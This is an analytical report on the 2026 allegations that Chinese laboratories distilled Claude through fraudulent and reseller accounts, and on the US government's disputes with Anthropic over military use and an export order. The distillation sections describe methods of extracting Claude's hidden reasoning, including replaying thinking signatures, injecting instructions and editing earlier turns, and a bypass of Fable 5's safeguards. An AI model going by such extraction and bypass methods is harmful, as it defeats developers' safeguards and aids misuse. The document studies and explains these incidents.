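On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
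| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and using and coordinating software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in step. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits a company looking for the best model to distill, though ordinary developers often switch to new models quickly too.

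The laboratories reached Claude through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to separate them before counting. It has described the patterns it looks for, but not how often it misidentifies requests. Its totals could be too high if they include unrelated customers' requests, or too low if it missed some accounts.

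Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Google had reported similar activity. Their accounts make Anthropic's more believable, although all three companies would gain from action against Chinese competitors.

### Alibaba and the rerouted customers

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, alleging that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. They allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts. That was more exchanges than the February total for all three laboratories. The newsletter Interconnected had argued that independent laboratories distil because they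 lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology groups need distillation less because they can use their parent's data. If Anthropic is right, people linked to Qwen distilled Claude even though Qwen could draw on Alibaba's data.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gave new and much larger figures:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
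| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the June letter and 1.6 million a day from May to July. Either Alibaba sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

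Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi, and showed them Claude's answers. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from selected users of programming tools and showed them Claude's answers, and in one case exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude to create training data, but did not show them Claude's answers.

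If this is true, some customers judged Kimi by Claude's work. Tests that download Kimi's weights and run them independently avoid this problem, so they are more reliable than customers' impressions.

Two more laboratories got their data indirectly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that the reseller's purpose was to collect training data. That is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only American models because its customers want them.

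### What the American agencies added

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three American agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu), and judged that China's government probably knew about the campaigns. They also claimed that distillation was the "core" of these companies' development strategy, whereas Anthropic had claimed only that the laboratories' progress depended on it "in significant part".

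The agencies may have evidence that companies lack, so their agreement gives the companies' claims some support. But two of their details are doubtful. They write that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original versions in December 2024 and January 2025, before most of the American models on the list existed. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The agencies may mean DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1, but copying for those updates could not have helped train the originals.

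They also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so Moonshot had little time to use it. In its own report two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case had involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Fable's safeguards got in the way, so Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model.

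### How Claude's answers train another model

A laboratory can use a stronger model at several stages of training. Take again the laboratory that wants its model to repair broken computer programs:

- Answers to imitate. The laboratory trains its model to reproduce Claude's repairs and explanations, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
- Grades. The laboratory's own model writes several repairs, and Claude scores each one against a list of criteria. The scores then guide reinforcement learning, even for work that software cannot check, such as a legal memo.
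- Tasks. Claude invents thousands of broken programs, with tests to check whether a repair works. The laboratory's model practises on them and learns from its own attempts.

Claude can also help with other parts of model development. Anthropic alleged that Zhipu used it to clean training data and that Alibaba used it to research the design of its own models. A count of exchanges doesn't distinguish between all these uses.

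Researchers originally used "distillation" for a more precise kind of copying, as Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. In the original method, the smaller model learns the probability that the larger one gives to every possible next word. After "The capital of France is", that might be 97% for "Paris" and tiny amounts for thousands of other words. A customer of Claude normally sees only the words Claude chose, so a rival has much less to learn from.

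A model's written reasoning is the most valuable part of its output for distillation, because another model can learn the method as well as the answer. Anthropic therefore hides Claude's raw reasoning and gives customers a summary. It also sends a coded reference, called a thinking signature, which lets its system find the full reasoning when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signature, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn the signature back into the full text. Alibaba instead added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

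Anthropic has since introduced a safeguard that stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The safeguard cannot recover reasoning that laboratories have already collected.

### How much ability could this explain?

Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That could overestimate the new text a laboratory gained, because in a long task each request often repeats the whole conversation so far. The table therefore includes a lower assumption of 1,000 new tokens per exchange.

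| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 150,000 | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

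Lambert compared his estimate with Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning examples, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable. DeepSeek's February total is at most a fifth of Olmo's, and he expected it to have a negligible effect. Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals could have improved their models meaningfully. Alibaba's total is so large that imitation alone probably does not explain it. Many of its exchanges may have been steps in long programming tasks. At 50 exchanges per task, 151 million exchanges would be only about 3 million tasks.

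But a large amount of good data does not guarantee a good model. Lambert noted that researchers have often trained a model on a stronger one's answers and made it worse. In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, he argued that distillation was becoming less important as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly learns from its own attempts, so the laboratory must generate them on its own chips. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one may fit better into a laboratory's training. He thought distillation helped most when a laboratory entered a new field, such as advanced physics, and needed a first set of good examples.

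Lambert, who has built such models himself, is persuasive about the final stages of training. But he called the samples taken by DeepSeek and others very small. That fits the February disclosure but not July's, in which Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, about 80 times the February figure. Even a few hundred thousand well-chosen pieces of reasoning could save a laboratory months of work at the start.

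Anthropic replied in September that it had found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also found that better reasoning carried over to other subjects, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic did not publish the size of the gains in the report. It could settle much of the dispute by training two copies of the same open model, one with such data and one without, and publishing both sets of scores.

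Lambert concluded in February that Anthropic was right to be concerned but that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training. This fits the earlier rough calculation that differences in compute alone could explain most of the gap between Chinese and American models. The agencies' claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development needs much stronger evidence than they or Anthropic have published.

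### Does distillation need many chips?

Anthropic's claim that chip controls also limit distillation looks weak for supervised fine-tuning. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, the data attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February comes to about 1% of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Anthropic or its cloud partners also supplied the computing power to generate Claude's answers.

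Lambert therefore describes distillation as a way to get more compute. He thinks a laboratory can get access to a banned model much more easily than it can smuggle tens of thousands of chips. This is a different reason to think chip controls have an effect, since laboratories short of chips have more reason to copy, but copying can also undo some of that effect. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, which still takes many chips after a laboratory has finished copying.

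### Is it unfair to call this an attack?

The most common objection is that everyone distils. Lambert considers AI-written training data perhaps the most useful tool for improving models day to day. American academics once worried that using a commercial model's answers would break its terms, but he knows of no action against smaller developers who used them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert warned that the phrase "distillation attacks" could make an ordinary research method sound criminal.

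Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. It objects to the secrecy and to the use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys. That answers the comparison with Thinking Machines well, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use and Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude. But the objection is stronger against some laboratories than others, because using a stolen card is fraud anywhere, while buying saved conversations from a reseller may only break a contract that the buyer never signed.

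Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, put the payment at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works and noted a separate case over data from Reddit. The settlement weakens any claim that Anthropic has always respected other people's rights over its training material, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese laboratories did what Anthropic alleges.

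The day after the agencies' warning, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. In the remarks the newspaper reported, the ministry defended the technique itself, to which Anthropic does not object, but did not address the fake accounts.

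The laboratories have said less. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when it covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times by 25 June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months later. He called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" that Chinese companies were climbing (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

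The laboratories' silence proves nothing, since their lawyers may have advised it. But outsiders can see one sign of copying, which is that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to supervised fine-tuning on Claude's output. A model could also learn it from Claude's answers posted on the internet, so the sign is suggestive but does not show how much a laboratory copied.

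### Washington's response

The US government adopted Anthropic's view of the problem within two months of the February disclosure. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum about campaigns by foreign organisations "principally based in China". According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he said they used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. He promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with American laboratories. The legal research group LawAI noted that he also recognised legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of making open models. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the memorandum was meant to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

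A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

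The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a research group that supports the bill's aim, criticised the bill's definition of the offence as too broad because it relies heavily on violations of a company's terms of service. Anthropic or OpenAI could widen the offence by rewriting its own terms. The group also doubted that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets were enough to stop large state-backed campaigns. IAPS wanted the White House to go further by addressing the link between distillation and access to chips.

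On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies and add them to the Entity List if their distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property (Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). Being listed could hurt a laboratory more than losing access to Claude.

Members of both parties and both chambers have also introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let companies share more information about distillation and other threats, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The bill is close to what Anthropic asked for in May. Sharing information is useful because a laboratory that spreads its requests over Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini may look harmless to each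 company.

The agencies' September advice is riskier for ordinary customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as around-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. But a legitimate company that runs automated jobs overnight could show the same signs and get worse results without knowing why.

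### Theft of secrets and weights

Distillers learn from a model's outputs, while spies could steal its weights or the methods behind it, and Amodei has warned about both kinds of theft. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and were only "a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they "may be succeeding". He named China as a country known for industrial espionage and asked the US government for help, but he did not describe a specific case.

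Such secrets are hard to protect because they are short. A formula that halved the cost of a training run would save $50 million on a $100 million run, and an employee could memorise it. Chip controls would not stop that employee from passing it on, and a rival that used it could claim to have found it independently.

Model weights are harder to steal because they take up so much space. Those of DeepSeek's V3, for example, would fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A laboratory can therefore make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might help someone make biological or other weapons. But its policy at the time did not require those protections to withstand a state programme that specifically targeted the company, which is the threat at the centre of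 Anthropic's argument about China.

None of the best-known documented thefts from American AI developers involved Anthropic. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. Prosecutors said he was building a company in China at the time of the thefts. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and taken details about its technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Neither case involved the theft of a model's weights.

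Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Anthropic's 2026 accusations against Chinese laboratories concern Claude's answers and reasoning, not its weights or Anthropic's code. The lack of accusations about weights or code is only weak evidence that nobody has taken Anthropic's secrets, because someone could copy a formula without leaving the kind of record that millions of requests to Claude leave.

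## Why has the US government acted against Anthropic on national-security grounds?

Anthropic has urged the US government to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and in 2026 the government twice used national-security powers against the company. The Defense Department excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to allow two military uses. A few months later, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from accessing Anthropic's newest models.

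### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

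At first the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

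On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

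### The ban and the reasons for it

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it had up to six months to stop. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

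Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

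Michael later said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to either ban. This is the department's best argument, since a commander cannot wait for a supplier's approval during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued more broadly that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

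The fear of sabotage has much less support. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude Gov once it is installed, and it cannot read the department's prompts. The government eventually dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the installed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two bans were only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no direct way to see whether the department kept them.

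### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge each label in a different court. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. The final rulings also differed:

| | Lin's court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2 to 1 |
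| Law | A 2010 law on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | A 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks this label and related measures by other agencies | This label stays in force |

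Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning in Washington. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot keep using an old version forever, so Anthropic could train the next model in a way that denies the department a function it needs. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law.

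Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that the word covers deliberate deception, not restrictions that a supplier states openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that trains AI models, since OpenAI and Google also decide how their next versions behave. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Anthropic's refusal gave the department a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, to say they were "very close" to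 agreeing a contract, which does not fit the idea of a hostile supplier.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

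Defence contractors must remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the department could give that instruction at any time, which makes Claude risky for companies that depend on military contracts.

Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. Press reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, the model that finds software flaws. In December Anthropic opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers can use it on material covered by US arms-export rules. Yet on 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic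 was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Does the refusal fit with arming democracies?

Amodei wants democracies armed with AI, but within limits he set out in his January 2026 essay, weeks before the ultimatum. The refusal is consistent with those limits.

It is harder to say who should set the limits. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company can still decline to sell a product for a particular use, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. But if every leading American laboratory insisted on the same terms, a few companies would be limiting the military in ways that Congress had not.

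OpenAI says its contracts with the department also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the department accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had refused from Anthropic, or OpenAI's wording gives the military more freedom. Amodei suspected the second, and in an internal memo in February he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

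The dispute also works against Anthropic's strategy towards China. A lead in AI gives democracies a military advantage only if their armies use the best models, and the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek's. Michael told CNBC that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". But according to the same Freedom Bunker article, CNBC had reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael also said that Anthropic forbids using Claude to manage battles and develop weapons, restrictions that go well beyond the two bans in the court record. He may have had Anthropic's stricter commercial terms in mind.

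### The order of 12 June

The second case concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had kept Mythos models to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a version for the public with safeguards against hacking. The order followed within days:

1. Someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude, warned the government about it, according to an unnamed person close to the White House quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.
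2. The administration raised the problem with Anthropic, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was.
3. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered its own foreign employees.
4. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Its other models stayed available.
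5. On Saturday, Albergotti reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.
6. The government lifted the order about 18 days after issuing it.

American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This probably explains how an export order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. The order did not require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic said it had no other way to be sure of complying. That is believable because Anthropic checks the identity of only some users and could hardly have determined the nationality of the rest in one evening.

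### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, posted the fullest public account from the administration's side on X. Anthropic gave its version in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the bypass? | Sacks mentioned a warning but not its source; an unnamed person named Amazon and said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials | It understood that someone had shown the government one possible bypass |
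| How serious was it? | Serious, but easy to resolve, according to Sacks | It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, according to Sacks, who said Amodei would not fix it; an unnamed official blamed "recklessness" | Its statement did not address this charge, but argued that no developer can prevent every bypass |
| Had a China-linked group used Mythos? | One unnamed person said officials suspected it | The White House had not raised it in their talks about the bypass and the order |

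Amazon neither confirmed nor denied its part, and said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

According to Anthropic, the bypass consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which security teams do every day. It could still help attackers, who could exploit the same flaws. Anthropic's better argument is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find and fix such flaws. Independent testers could check this by giving both models the same code. If Anthropic is right, the order did very little to limit hackers, who could use another model.

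The suspicion about China has the weakest support. Albergotti could not establish which group was involved, how it got access or how the White House found out. None of the state-linked Chinese cases in Anthropic's September report involved a Mythos model, but the report covers only selected cases. Even if the suspicion was correct, a ban based on nationality was a crude response. Chinese users often reach Claude through resellers and false identities, and the order also cut off honest customers in allied countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards weeks earlier.

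### Did Anthropic invite the order?

Some people in the technology industry blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the government's action. The *Financial Times* examined the official statements, social media posts and articles that the company and Amodei published in 2026. It found that five words in every 1,000 related to "risk, regulation, or restrictions", compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

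The count confirms that Anthropic discusses these subjects roughly eight times as often, but it includes more than warnings. Anthropic spent much of the year arguing for restrictions on China and against the government's restrictions on Anthropic, and both could have raised its total. The count also doesn't show why officials acted.

The charge is partly true. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, so officials had reason to worry when they heard that someone had got past the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic's opponents have also used its warnings against it in court. In November a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the military case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

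But neither side's account of June makes the warnings the immediate cause. Sacks blamed Amodei's response to the bypass and denied that the earlier military dispute played any part. Lawrence quotes an official who also blamed the company's reaction. If Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were accurate, withholding them would not have made the model safer and would have left officials less able to judge it. The warnings probably made the order easier to justify, but they don't explain why the government made it so broad.

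The order also differed from what Anthropic had asked for. Amodei wants binding rules for frontier AI, a theme of his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The letter Anthropic received took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern, and the company says officials had described their evidence only verbally. Asking for a licensing system does not mean agreeing to let officials withdraw a product overnight, but Anthropic could not control how this administration would use the power it had asked the government to take on.

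### The dilemma of export controls

Customers abroad learned in June that the US government could cut off an American model without notice. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said businesses cannot rely on something that "could be switched off", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. In the same article, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research group in Washington, said such controls encourage buyers to look for other suppliers. He thought this was a big advantage for open models, which no government can switch off. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese.

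William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, says in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that the order raises an old problem, which also arose with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Controlling too little gives adversaries technology with military uses, while controlling too much deprives a country's own companies of the sales that pay for new products and leads foreign buyers and governments to develop alternatives. Reinsch thinks both supporters of strict controls and advocates of exporting widely are wrong, but he sees no clearly better policy. Writing while the order was in force, he expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better safeguards and more testing, though he doubted that any such fix would last.

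Anthropic usually stresses the danger of controlling too little. It can defend chip controls and still object to the June order, because chip controls target particular countries and the order applied to every foreigner. But the risk of losing customers is more immediate for models than for chips, because a company can often switch to another model in days, while a country needs years to build a chip industry.

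Reinsch compares the contest to a marathon, which a country can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner. He prefers running faster, while Anthropic wants the United States to do both. The June order slowed an American company without slowing Chinese laboratories' work on their own models.

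## Does Anthropic profit from its position on China?

Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition. It sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open-weight models from China, and several measures it recommends would hold those competitors back. But profit alone does not explain its conduct. It has turned away customers, criticised its chip supplier and opposed a ban that would have protected its sales, though it has also accepted money from an authoritarian state.

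### The charge

The strongest version of the charge is that Anthropic's staff could sincerely believe a rival's free model is dangerous and still find that belief easier to hold because the company benefits from it. A company that sells access to a closed model loses business when a rival publishes one that is nearly as good and free to download. It can't beat the free model on price, but it can persuade officials that the model is dangerous. The government may then restrict the model, and cautious businesses may avoid it even without a restriction.

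Wilcox (2026), a software engineer and business adviser, put the charge harshly in the Blaze, a conservative American outlet, a week after Anthropic's share offering. He wrote that its business depends on keeping models "closed, proprietary, and expensive". He also objected that it had hired former Biden officials to work on policy. China's state-run Global Times had interviewed several Chinese critics in September, in an article that the Communist Party's newspaper republished as People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Most of the prominent critics have interests of their own:

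| Critic | Date | Charge | Critic's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | June 2025 | Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" | Sells chips and wants to sell them to China |
| David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | October 2025 | Anthropic has a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" | Venture capitalist who invests in start-ups |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | November 2025 | The public is "being played by people who want regulatory capture" | Meta published open-weight models |
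| Chamath Palihapitiya, investor | September 2026 | Amodei's plan would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" | Said in 2025 that his company had moved much of its work to Moonshot's cheaper Kimi K2 |
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | September 2026 | Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open models | Works at a leading Chinese university |
| Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen AI institute | September 2026 | Calling AI decisive for national security raises Anthropic's valuation | Works in Chinese AI research |

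Huang was answering Amodei's warnings about jobs and safety, and Amodei called Huang's version an outrageous lie. Sacks was complaining about state AI laws. Neither was talking about China. LeCun, however, was reacting to Anthropic's report on the Chinese hacking campaign, and the September critics were reacting to Amodei's call to slow China's progress.

Liu, who once worked with Amodei, argues that an AI company gains when people see it as "strategic infrastructure", because this makes it more important to policymakers and investors. But that status has also hurt Anthropic considerably, since the government used national-security powers against it twice in 2026.

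### The July 2026 dispute over open models

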